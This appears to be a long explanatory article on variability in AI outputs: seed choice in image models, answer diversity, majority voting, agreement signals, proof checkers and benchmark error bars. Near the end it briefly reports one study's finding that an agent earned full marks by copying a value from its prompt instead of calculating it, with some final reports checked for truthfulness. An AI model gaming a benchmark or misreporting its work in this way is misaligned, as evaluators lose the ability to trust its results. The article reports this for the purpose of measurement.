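The researchers measured the gain in image quality with four image models, four sets of prompts and four scoring programs, which made 64 comparisons. In each, they compared their tool, Naïve PAINE, with ordinary generation and with Golden Noise, a rival that modifies the starting noise. Naïve PAINE came first in more than 30 and second in more than 20.

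The gains were small. On PickScore, which the tool was trained to predict, the average gain over ordinary generation works out to about 0.05 points, on a scale where the averages for different prompts ran from about 17 to 27. On HPSv2, another scoring program, the gain was clearer, at about 1.1 points on scores of around 30. No people judged the images, and the researchers acknowledge that the scoring programs may share the same biases. The tool therefore seems to improve the odds of a good image slightly, while most of the random variation remains.

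### Lucky seeds

If a noise that suits one prompt rarely suits another, searching for a seed that works well across prompts is of little use. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* had reached a different conclusion in 2024, after testing 1,024 seeds on more than 22,000 prompts with two models, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL Turbo, and generating about 46 million images.

The researchers rated each seed by its FID, which measures how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real photographs, with lower scores being better. With Stable Diffusion 2.0, seed 469 scored 21.60 and seed 696 scored 31.97, and the seeds ranked in much the same order on a second set of 10,000 prompts. Some seeds tended to produce gray images, borders or white skies whatever the prompt. With the same seed, a horse stayed in roughly the same place when an adjective in the prompt changed. The researchers also trained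 a program to identify which seed had produced an image, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time.

Choosing good seeds helped much less than the gap between seeds 469 and 696 suggests. The researchers picked 65 "golden" seeds for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and tested them on new prompts. The golden seeds had an FID of 19.05, about 1.5% better than the 19.33 for randomly chosen seeds. Both sets beat the best single seed, probably because FID also rewards variety and images from one seed share the same quirks.

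The two studies can both be right. A seed with a small general advantage will stand out in an average over 10,000 prompts, but on any one prompt that advantage may be tiny compared with the effect of how well the noise happens to suit the subject. The studies also used different measures of quality and mostly different models.

### Why a new seed may change little

Many newer image generators, including FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, are flow models. These also turn noise into an image step by step, but they learn from straight paths between the two. In training, software mixes a picture with noise in varying proportions, and the model learns which direction leads from the noise to the picture. To make a new image, the software starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts it slightly in the direction the model predicts.

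An image model may produce nearly the same picture from a new seed. In *Don't Settle at the Mode!*, Bhat, Parihar and colleagues (2026) show that FLUX.1-dev generates nearly identical images for the prompt "a portrait photo of a woman". *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026) links this problem to the early steps of generation, when the overall layout is forming. During those steps, part of the model's internal calculation follows much the same path whatever the seed.

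Bhat and colleagues restored variety by changing that internal calculation. Adding random noise to the half-finished images damaged them, but adding it to the model's internal features made the images more varied and caused only mild flaws. Their final method generates several images together and pushes their features apart during the first fifth of the process. It then runs the features through the same part of the model again, which keeps the images realistic and faithful to the prompt.

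Developers also train faster versions of image models that need only a few steps, which can further reduce variety. *Phased DMD* (2025) compared 40-step models with four-step versions, using seeds 0 to 7 for every prompt. The 40-step models produced the most varied images, while earlier four-step methods often produced similar close-ups. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) changed only the first step of such fast models. This raised one measure of variety by 37% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and 39% for its successor, although not every measure of quality improved.

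Image services often add a language model. *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that this model expands the user's short prompt into a detailed caption before the image model starts. The language model may write a different caption each time, so fixing the seed no longer guarantees the same image. If the captions are similar, the images will tend to look alike.

### Sameness in open-ended text

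In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how much language models repeat themselves when many answers would be acceptable. They built InfinityChat from about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. More than half asked for creative content, and about 15% asked for ideas. They gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each model, with random token sampling turned on.

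To compare the answers, the researchers converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two answers with identical embeddings have a similarity of 1. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity of its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, whereas answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise phone cases, and two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

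In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argued that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and usually a length and tone. They looked instead at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains, but less than the first comparison implied.

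It is also unclear whether people would do better. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and people asked for a metaphor on the spot might often choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Choosing ideas with dice

Geng and colleagues propose Gacha Decoding, a method for making a model's answers more varied. It is named after the same toy machines as the essay about language models, but it uses the random draw as a tool.

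Suppose a user wants a story about a dog. The language model first identifies the choices that will shape the story, such as the setting and the dog's role. It then lists at least 32 possible settings, and ordinary software picks one with a random number generator. If the software picks ancient Rome, the model lists roles that would suit a dog in ancient Rome, and the software picks again. After four choices, the model lists eight complete plans, the software picks one, and the model writes the story. For chat requests, where each list has at least 24 options, four choices and a final plan allow more than 2.6 million combinations.

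The researchers measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct answers a set contains. A set of identical answers scores 1, and a set of answers with nothing in common scores the number of answers. They counted only answers whose quality was at least close to the average for direct sampling, which means sending the original request again and again. These are some of the results for Claude Opus 4.8, with 256 answers to each request:

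| Method | Variety of chat answers | Chat answers good enough to count | Variety of stories | Stories good enough to count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 1.84 | 94.8% | 5.53 | 79.5% |
| Asking for a list of answers | 7.87 | 88.7% | 5.65 | 19.0% |
| Gacha Decoding | 13.12 | 79.5% | 11.84 | 97.8% |

On chat requests from InfinityChat, Gacha Decoding's answers scored 7.1 times as high for variety as those from direct sampling. This is good evidence that the answers were much more varied, but it does not mean that they contained seven times as many ideas. The score depends on embeddings, so a shared topic lowers it. For example, 256 answers that all expressed different ideas would score only about 10 if each pair had a similarity of 0.7.

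The extra variety also had drawbacks. About one chat answer in five was invalid, compared with one in twenty for direct sampling. Each answer takes about seven requests to the model instead of one. For short answers, asking for a list gives much of the benefit with far less effort, but the stories in such lists were mostly poor. Gacha Decoding did better on stories, improving both variety and quality over direct sampling. That comparison slightly favors Gacha Decoding, because the instructions named the features the researchers used to measure variety, such as setting and tone.

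The random number generator matters because language models are bad at choosing at random. When the researchers told Opus 4.8 to pick from its own lists, the variety of its chat answers halved, because it favored options near the middle. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) found similar biases in models asked to flip a fair coin.

Their remedy was to have the model write a random string of characters and calculate its choice from that, for example by adding up the characters' code numbers and answering "heads" if the total is even. This reduced a measure of bias by 92% in DeepSeek-R1, although QwQ-32B, which was already close to fair, did slightly worse. A random string does not supply the model with new ideas, however, and when Geng and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 random strings with its chat requests, the variety score rose only from 1.84 to 2.89.

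Choosing tokens more randomly is a poor substitute for using a list of ideas. With the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, raising the temperature to 3 increased the variety score for chat answers from 2.41 to at most 3.46. The same setting reduced the score for stories from 5.25 to 0.44, because few stories were still good enough to count. Gacha Decoding scored 10.08 on chat with the same model, and 9.62 even with greedy decoding.

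### Variety in more capable models

Geng and colleagues also found that direct sampling tends to become less varied as models improve. They compared five Qwen 3.5 models of different sizes, measuring ability with an instruction-following test. On chat and image requests, the better models gave less varied results. On stories, variety hardly changed, scoring 5.85 for a 2-billion-parameter model and 5.79 for a 27-billion-parameter one.

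Gacha Decoding produced more varied outputs with better models on all three kinds of task, because a model that follows instructions well can list more good options. Five models from one family are too few to establish a general rule, but the decline in variety under direct sampling fits the evidence that reinforcement learning concentrates a model's answers on fewer approaches. This concentration often helps with mathematics problems, but when a user asks for ideas, it removes some of the variety they wanted.

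### Are brilliant answers rare draws?

Language models' metaphors about time roughly match the hypothetical distribution in *The Insight Gacha*, where 90 of 100 draws are obvious and only one is brilliant. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 answers from the InfinityChat study, 90.2% compared time to a river. The next most common comparison, to a thief, appeared in 4.5%, and many others appeared in a handful of answers each. In 750 answers from a newer set of models, 80.5% compared time to a river.

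The essay is therefore right that most draws are obvious, at least for this request. But the researchers also tested 11 other topics and found that answers about time were among the least varied. Some of the rare metaphors came from answers that offered several to choose from. The river's share rose to 85.1% among the newer answers that gave only one metaphor.

A rare answer is not necessarily brilliant. A thief is a less common image for time than a river, but nobody rated whether it was better. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 people to judge each of many pairs of answers to open-ended requests. The judges often disagreed about which answer was better, so whether an answer is brilliant depends partly on the reader.

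The essay's figures also suggest that repeating a request can help. If each draw had an independent 1% chance of being brilliant, 100 draws would produce at least one brilliant idea 63% of the time. But some good possibilities may be much rarer than that. Geng and colleagues asked for a short horror story set in a Singapore apartment building, and none of the 256 directly sampled stories addressed the reader as "you". If such stories had made up 1% of draws, at least one would have appeared about 92% of the time. Gacha Decoding produced several. This is one example selected by the researchers, and a second-person story may be no better than any other, but it illustrates how repeating a request can keep missing a whole kind of answer.

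The idea of a jackpot fits images less well. Kim and colleagues assume, without testing it, that the quality scores for one prompt follow a bell curve. On a bell curve, the best of 20 images will be about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Extra draws would bring smaller and smaller improvements, with no sudden leap. Similarly, when the researchers let their tool choose from more noises for a picture of an astronaut on a horse, going from 20 to 1,280, the composition improved by less each time.

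A user who wants something unusual may do better to reword the request than to repeat it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings of their request for a metaphor. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling images, and another told it to work out what most language models would write and then do something different. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% among the answers that the labeling model could classify. The share of answers it could not classify rose from 20% to about 40% or more, and the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. The researchers did not test whether the new metaphors were better.

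## Choosing among several answers

Running a model many times helps only if someone can pick out a good answer afterward. The gacha essay treats this as a serious obstacle, because nothing marks which outputs are good. Users can try to identify them by taking the most common answer, treating agreement between runs as a sign of confidence, or checking each answer against something outside the model.

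### Majority voting

Suppose a question has two options and a model picks the right one on 70% of runs. If the model answers five times independently, the majority is right whenever at least three answers are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

Voting therefore raises the chance of a right answer from 70% to 84%. But if the model picks the right option on only 40% of runs, voting lowers the chance to 32%. Both effects grow with more runs. With 51 runs, the chance is more than 99% in the first case and about 7% in the second. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in a theorem about juries, which *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) dates to 1785.

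When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority, as long as it is more common than any single wrong answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that voting can work even if a model is right on 30% of runs, provided its wrong answers vary. In 100 runs, the right answer might get 30 votes while seven wrong answers get 10 each. But if 50 runs gave the same wrong answer, the right one would lose.

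Wang and colleagues introduced voting among a language model's answers in 2022 and called it self-consistency. On each run, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the software counts only the final answers. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Google's PaLM model got 56.5% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems right with one run and 74.4% with a vote among 40 runs.

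Recent gains from voting are smaller, partly because models make fewer mistakes. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) had several open-weight models answer each of 1,171 questions eight times. On the MATH500 test, voting among the eight answers added 1.1 percentage points for models that reasoned before answering and 3.5 points for those that did not. The reasoning models were already right about 95% of the time, so they had less room to improve. In both groups, voting removed about a quarter of the errors.

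### Why shared errors weaken a vote

The calculation with five runs assumed a single success rate, but real success rates vary from question to question. Suppose a model always answers half of a set of two-option questions correctly and gets each of the others right on 40% of runs. Its average is still 70%, but a vote among five runs lowers it to 66%, because voting makes the model less accurate on the harder questions and can't improve its perfect score on the rest.

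*Model Capability Dominates* expresses the effect of shared errors as a number of effective votes:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of runs and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if runs fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. With a correlation of 0.3, eight runs are equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes. A hundred runs are equivalent to about 3.3, and adding more makes almost no difference. According to the paper, trying to make the errors less alike by giving each run a different strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backward, doesn't work, and the model's own ability matters far more.

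Voting can lower accuracy on most questions even when it raises the average. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) asked two small models each of GPQA-Diamond's 198 science questions 64 times. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 66% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because voting greatly improved accuracy on a few questions. These are weak models on a hard test where guessing would score 25%, so a stronger model should have fewer questions on which its most common answer is wrong.

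However, a stronger model's remaining errors may be more alike. Althoubi compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, keeping everything else about the models the same. On GPQA-Diamond, two wrong answers from the larger model to the same question matched 74% of the time with reasoning and 61% without it. Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning in all ten such comparisons. The pattern also held in all nine comparisons with enough questions on which both modes made repeated errors, so it is not just because reasoning eliminates the easier mistakes.

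Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which the models were right less than half the time, from 37% to 14% on average. This made voting less likely to go wrong and roughly offset the harm from errors being more alike.

Different models can make the same errors, and polling them can be less accurate than using the best one alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) combined 15 models' answers to multiple-choice questions by vote. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Giving weak models the same vote as strong ones may also explain part of the gap.

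At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper treats as evidence of the group's knowledge. That reading is too generous, because 15 random guesses among four options would include the right answer about as often.

The shared mistakes about Colombian law seem to conflict with Tan and colleagues' finding that one model's repeated errors seldom reappeared in another. The kind of question may explain the difference. An open trivia question can have countless wrong answers, but a multiple-choice question has only a few, and its writer usually meant at least one of them to be tempting.

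Giving confident answers more weight does not improve the vote either. Althoubi tested seven ways to do this, using signals such as the probabilities of an answer's tokens. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and test beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of comparisons. The weighted vote nearly always chose the same answer as the majority. With one Qwen3 model, a high probability for the final answer was a sign of a correct answer when reasoning was off but of an error when it was on.

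### Agreement as a sign of confidence

A vote produces a winner even when the runs barely agree, so the size of the majority may help show how much to trust the answer. Agreement is easy to measure when the answers are single letters or numbers, but when they are sentences, software has to recognize that "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are the same answer.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed a solution known as semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues built on it in 2024. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes how the 2024 version works. A model answers the question several times, and a second model checks whether each new answer implies an earlier one and the earlier one implies it. If both are true, the answers go into the same group. The software then measures how widely the answers are spread across groups. If p_i is the share of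 answers in group i, a simple version of the formula is:

H = −Σ p_i × log₂(p_i)

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers a question about the capital of Canada with "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". Two of the four answers name Toronto and the other two each name a different city, so the entropy is 1.5. A value this high is a useful warning. But if the model had answered Toronto all four times, the entropy would be 0, the same as if it had correctly answered Ottawa all four times.

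Confident repeated errors therefore escape detection, and can even look safer than correct answers. In Tan and colleagues' test of repeated errors, semantic entropy scored 0.36 on science questions answered by a Mistral model, well below chance. The test counted only errors that were the same in every run, while some correct answers had a few runs that gave a different answer. A detector that used the internal signals of a second model as well as the first did much better than one that used only the first model's. For a small Llama model, adding the second model's signals raised the score on science questions from 0.73 to 0.83.

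In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, in sets of 50 answers to the same question. In every comparison, the majority answer was more likely to be right when agreement was higher, but the correlation was only between 0.20 and 0.59. On GPQA, 77% of GPT-4.1's results had at least 80% agreement, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those.

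The smaller GPT-4.1 mini repeated its answers less often, but its high-agreement answers were also wrong less often, at 36%. In a separate comparison, telling it to reason step by step reduced the error rate for high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%. Ding did not study models trained to reason before they answer, and current models may do better. However, Althoubi found that reasoning made wrong answers more likely to match.

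Some of the agreement between runs came from the order of the options. Althoubi reports that rearranging them in Ding's experiment reduced the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%. Anyone using a model on multiple-choice questions can shuffle the options between runs so that a tendency to pick option B isn't mistaken for knowledge.

*Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (Jourlin, 2026) describes an "agreement paradox". On 181 difficult questions, the model GPT-OSS was right 21% of the time when at least four of its five answers agreed, and 31% of the time when agreement was moderate. Jourlin had chosen questions that an earlier model always got wrong. This makes the result less surprising, because such a set will contain unusually many questions with a tempting wrong answer.

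Agreement was more useful on the full set of 500 questions from which these came. Jourlin had another model, Phi-4, answer each question five times, then gave GPT-OSS the questions on which those answers agreed least. Accuracy was 55.2%, compared with 52.4% when GPT-OSS received the same share of questions chosen at random. Bahuguna used agreement to reduce the number of answers collected. Qwen stopped after eight answers if at least 75% of them agreed, and otherwise gave 64. It averaged about 40 answers per question and was almost as accurate as when it always gave 64.

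Agreement seems better suited to deciding which questions need more work than to deciding which answers to believe.

### Checking answers with software

Voting can discard right answers a model has already produced. In Jourlin's combined system, at least one answer to a question was right 65.8% of the time, but the system chose a right one only 55.2% of the time. A verifier that recognized right answers could recover the difference.

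Verifiers are most valuable when success is rare. Suppose a model writes a correct program for a difficult task on 1% of runs. A vote will almost certainly miss the correct program if the failures have anything in common. But 300 independent runs have a 95% chance of producing at least one correct program, which a test suite can then identify.

The verifier has to be accurate, especially when the model is often wrong. For example, a test suite might accept every correct program but also 2% of the faulty ones. If half the model's programs are correct, 98% of the accepted ones will be. If only 1% are correct, the share falls to about 34%, because far more of the programs being tested are faulty. A better test suite would raise that share, but generating more programs would not.

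Proof checkers are among the strictest verifiers. In the programming language Lean, a mathematician or a model writes a proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows logically from earlier ones. The result does not depend on how fluent the proof is, who wrote it or how many attempts failed first. People still need to state the theorem correctly, because the kernel would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

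### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model that solve or make progress on 372 mathematics problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

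The model therefore made progress on about 9% of the problems it tried. Nobody had solved these problems before, so this is strong evidence that single runs can produce new mathematics. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

But the 9% figure doesn't measure how often repeated runs solve the same problem. The model might solve some of the other 3,600 or so problems on a second attempt, and it might fail to repeat some of its successes. Only repeated runs of the same problems could show whether it behaves more like Model A, which always solves the same tasks, or Model B, which solves any task some of the time.

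The release as a whole was more dependable than the individual attempts, but it still contained errors. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the mistake invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The case shows that a single error can affect several papers. The three manuscripts were about 0.4% of the release, though one day is too short to find every mistake.

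OpenAI published Lean versions of many of the proofs, but not all. Readers need to check that a theorem with a Lean proof is stated correctly and that the code passes Lean's checker, while someone still has to read the argument for the other results.

In August, OpenAI released solutions to ten long-standing problems and said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. Anyone planning to give the model a new problem would want to know, because the failures affect the expected cost. But they do not affect whether the ten proofs are correct, and neither does the number of attempts each proof took.

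### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take about 590 days to read at one line a second for eight hours a day.

Computers checked the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after confirming four things. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved that exact statement. Several proof checkers, including some written by third parties in other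 programming languages, accepted the proof.

Sutherland (2026) recorded many of these checks on the day of the release in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files compiled, and the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, the basic assumptions of ordinary mathematics in Lean. This rules out that the code had simply assumed what it was supposed to prove. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, but the results came from the checkers, and other people got the same results on their own computers.

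The proof gives almost no information about how reliable a single run of Claude is, because Alpöge guided the work and a finished proof does not show how many approaches failed. It does show that a person, a model that makes random choices and a strict checker can together produce a result that mathematicians accept with full confidence. No one had been able to prove the hypothesis in more than 160 years, yet anyone with a suitable computer can now check the proof. The gacha essay's dilemma, that people who can check a brilliant paper did not need a model to write it, therefore does not apply here.

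### Fixing the categories beforehand

Users sometimes want consistent answers to a question that has no single correct answer. For example, a company might ask a model every month what customers complain about most. If the categories change from one run to the next, the company can't tell whether the complaints have changed or the model has grouped the same complaints differently.

Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, measured this problem with what they call theme churn. For two runs that list K₁ and K₂ themes, of which M match in meaning, it is:

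churn = 1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂)

If two runs each list five themes and three of them match, the churn is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. Churn is 0 when every theme matches and 1 when none do.

The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 1,000 customer comments ten times for each of three questions, such as which problems troubled customers most. When the model read all the comments and grouped them itself, the average churn was 0.765, so only about one theme in four matched between runs. Splitting the comments into ten batches and combining the results raised churn slightly, to 0.841. Churn fell to 0.104 when software had already sorted the comments into saved categories, which the model looked up before it answered.

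The counts also became steadier. When the same theme appeared in two runs, the number of comments reported for it differed by about 24% on average without the saved categories and not at all with them. The comments that the model cited as examples did not depend on the categories, and they still changed about as much as before.

Churn scores depend on how similar two themes must be to count as a match. For Claude Fable 5 with 100 comments, the score without saved categories ranged from 0.36 under a loose rule to 0.81 under a strict one. The system with saved categories was more consistent under every rule the researchers tried. However, all the comments came from one private deployment, and the researchers did not rebuild the categories to check whether they would be the same. Some of the variation may have moved to the earlier stage, when software creates the categories.

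Bagal and colleagues also state that they measured stability rather than correctness: "A system can repeat the same wrong answer." If complaints about late refunds fall under "pricing" in the saved categories, every run could produce the same misleading total, and a manager who saw it every month might trust it more.

### Tasks with no cheap check

Test suites can't check much of the work people give to language models, such as deciding which complaint should come first in a list. The paper on Colombian law concludes that reliability in that field must come from better models or from grounding (tying an answer to source documents), not from consensus. Grounding makes part of an answer checkable. A lawyer can confirm in a few minutes that a cited article exists and matches the model's description. Whether a court would apply that article to an unusual contract is a matter of judgment, and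 it may take years to find out.

Experts can check answers when software can't, but their time is expensive. OpenAI describes a physics collaboration in which GPT-5.2 proposed a formula about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. An internal model then proved the formula, and the human authors verified it. That effort makes sense for one promising formula but not for hundreds of weak ones, so a low success rate is a much bigger problem when people do the checking.

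For business plans and personal advice, the only decisive test may be to act and see what happens. Repeating the question is a poor substitute because a model can give the same conventional advice every time. A shop owner who asks five times whether to open a second shop and gets "yes" each time has learned what the model usually recommends, but will not know whether the shop makes money until after signing the lease.

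## Measuring a system whose results vary

Companies usually report a model's ability as the percentage of tasks it gets right on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. The percentage alone does not show how much the score would change with different tasks or on another run, or whether the model would get the same tasks right again.

### Error bars for a benchmark score

Suppose a benchmark contains *n* questions from a large pool of similar ones, and a model answers each question *K* times. If p_i is its success rate on question i, the variance of its average score is

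variance = [Var(p_i) + mean(p_i(1 − p_i)) / K] / n

Var(p_i) measures how much the success rate differs between questions. The expression p_i(1 − p_i) measures how much results differ between runs of one question. It is 0 if the model is always right or always wrong, and peaks at 0.25 if the model is right half the time.

Suppose a model answers 500 questions once each and gets 80% right. With one run per question, the two parts of the variance always add up to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The variance of the score is 0.16 / 500 = 0.00032, and its square root, the standard error, is about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about ±3.5 points.

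More runs reduce only the variation between runs. If the 0.16 consists of 0.12 from differences between questions and 0.04 from differences between runs, extra questions help much more than extra runs:

| Test | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 500 questions, one run each | ±3.5 points |
| 500 questions, two runs each | ±3.3 points |
| 500 questions, five runs each | ±3.1 points |
| 1,000 questions, one run each | ±2.5 points |

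The margin is smaller if we only want to know whether the score would hold on a rerun of the same 500 questions. Differences between questions no longer matter, so the variance is 0.04 / 500 and the margin is about ±1.8 points.

Comparing two models on the same questions also reduces the uncertainty, because a hard question tends to be hard for both. Suppose one model scores 80% and another 82%. If the scores are treated as unrelated, the margin of error on their difference is about ±5 points. But if the models disagreed on only 30 questions, and the better one was right on 20 of them and the other on 10, the margin is about ±2.1 points. The two-point lead is then close to statistically significant, even though it is well within the ±5-point margin.

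*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 87 long professional tasks, with five runs of each. The variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task. The formula gives a margin of ±9.0 points for one run per task and ±8.2 points for five. With so few tasks, even a large gap between two agents may be due to chance.

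Differences between runs can still be large enough to matter. Sediqin and colleagues cite an analysis by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) of 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. Single-run scores varied by up to 6 points depending on which run the analysts picked.

### The same average from different answers

A model's score can stay steady while many of its answers change, because newly right answers offset newly wrong ones. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 993 practice questions about Scrum, a method for organizing software teams. Each model answered the questions five times with each of three kinds of prompt. Average accuracy ranged from about 90% to 97%, and a model's best and worst runs with the same prompt differed by only 0.2 to 1.6 points.

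The widest gap came from GPT-5 mini when the prompt told it to justify its answers from the official Scrum Guide. Its scores had a standard deviation of 0.583 points, or about 5.8 questions. If the runs were independent, 67 of the 993 answers would typically be right in one run and wrong in another. The two runs' totals would differ by only about 8, because the changes would go in both directions. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the true number of changed answers could be much lower or higher.

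With this many questions, a steady score is almost guaranteed, even when many individual answers change. If GPT-5 mini had a 92.4% chance of answering each question correctly, its score would have a standard deviation of only 0.84 points, but about 139 answers would change between right and wrong from one run to the next.

Vilar and colleagues also examined some of the wrong answers and concluded that the errors were systematic. For example, all three models answered "true" to the statement "the Product Backlog might commit to a Product Goal," whatever the prompt. The answer key marks it false because the Scrum Guide requires this commitment. However, the researchers looked for questions that every model got wrong, which makes errors look more systematic than they are overall. A flawed question can also cause a repeated error. When asked where to record improvements, all the models chose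 the next Sprint Backlog (the team's upcoming work) instead of the Product Backlog, but the Scrum Guide supports both answers.

Scores can be much less steady when models write longer answers. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues had 14 models answer 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes guidelines, backing each claim with an exact quotation. They repeated the whole test twice with the same settings. These are some of the results for the share of claims that the quotations fully supported:

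| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 60.3% | 68.8% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 66.8% | 63.4% | 64.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.2% | 59.3% | 63.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37.1% | 43.4% | 43.2% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash ranked above GPT-5.4 mini in the first round and below it in the second, so someone who ran only one of those rounds would have picked a different model depending on the round. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost the same score in the first two rounds even though its answers differed, with 522 claims in the first and 536 in the second.

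The scoring may have varied along with the models' answers. Ten of the 14 models scored lowest in the first round. If each round were equally likely to be a model's worst, that many would score lowest in the first round less than 1% of the time. Something common to all the models may therefore have changed between rounds, possibly the language model that judged whether each quotation supported its claim.

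Repeated rounds also help show whether a change to a prompt worked. When Zhang and colleagues asked for quotations that supported every point of a claim, GPT-5.4 mini's score rose by 18.3 points from its first round, more than twice its range across the three original rounds. Gemini 3.6 Flash gained 1.1 points, less than its 3.4-point range with the prompt unchanged.

### Passes that do not repeat

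Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional assignments. In five runs of each task, it passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time. With only one run per task, any of the other 12 could have counted as a success or a failure.

Sediqin and colleagues also compared the repeated runs with an earlier run whose score the benchmark had recorded. Among tasks with unstable results, those that passed in the recorded run scored lower on average in the repeated runs, and those that failed scored higher. Some of this is unavoidable, since a task with the top score can only stay the same or fall. Across all tasks, the changes almost canceled out, so they barely affected the average score.

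Estimates of how often a model's results change also vary between sets of runs. In the first set of repeated runs, Sonnet's result moved between pass, partial credit and fail on 25% of the 87 tasks. When the researchers repeated 50 of those tasks again, its result changed on 23 of them (46%). At the first rate, a random selection of 50 would have included about 13 unstable tasks.

Newer agents have the same problem. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a computer's command line, five recent models passed tasks 180 times on their first runs. In 68 of those cases, the model failed the same task in at least one of its four other runs. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43 of the 66 tasks on its first run but failed 21 of those at least once in its other four.

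A pass can also mislead even if it repeats. Sediqin and colleagues checked whether the benchmark's grader gave the same result again, whether the agent had done the work behind its answer, whether its final report was true and whether repeated runs agreed. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes on Agents' Last Exam met all four conditions. In one task about genetic variants, GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks by copying from the prompt a value it should have calculated. In five more runs, it scored 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0.

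The figure of 19 depends on how the researchers defined each check. They counted a pass as a failure if they could not rerun its grader, and excluding those cases raises the share from 23% to 26%. But their stability check required the repeated runs to agree only with one another, not with the recorded score, so the 19 include a Gemini result that originally scored 1 and then scored 0 on all five repeats.

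### Whether reliability is improving

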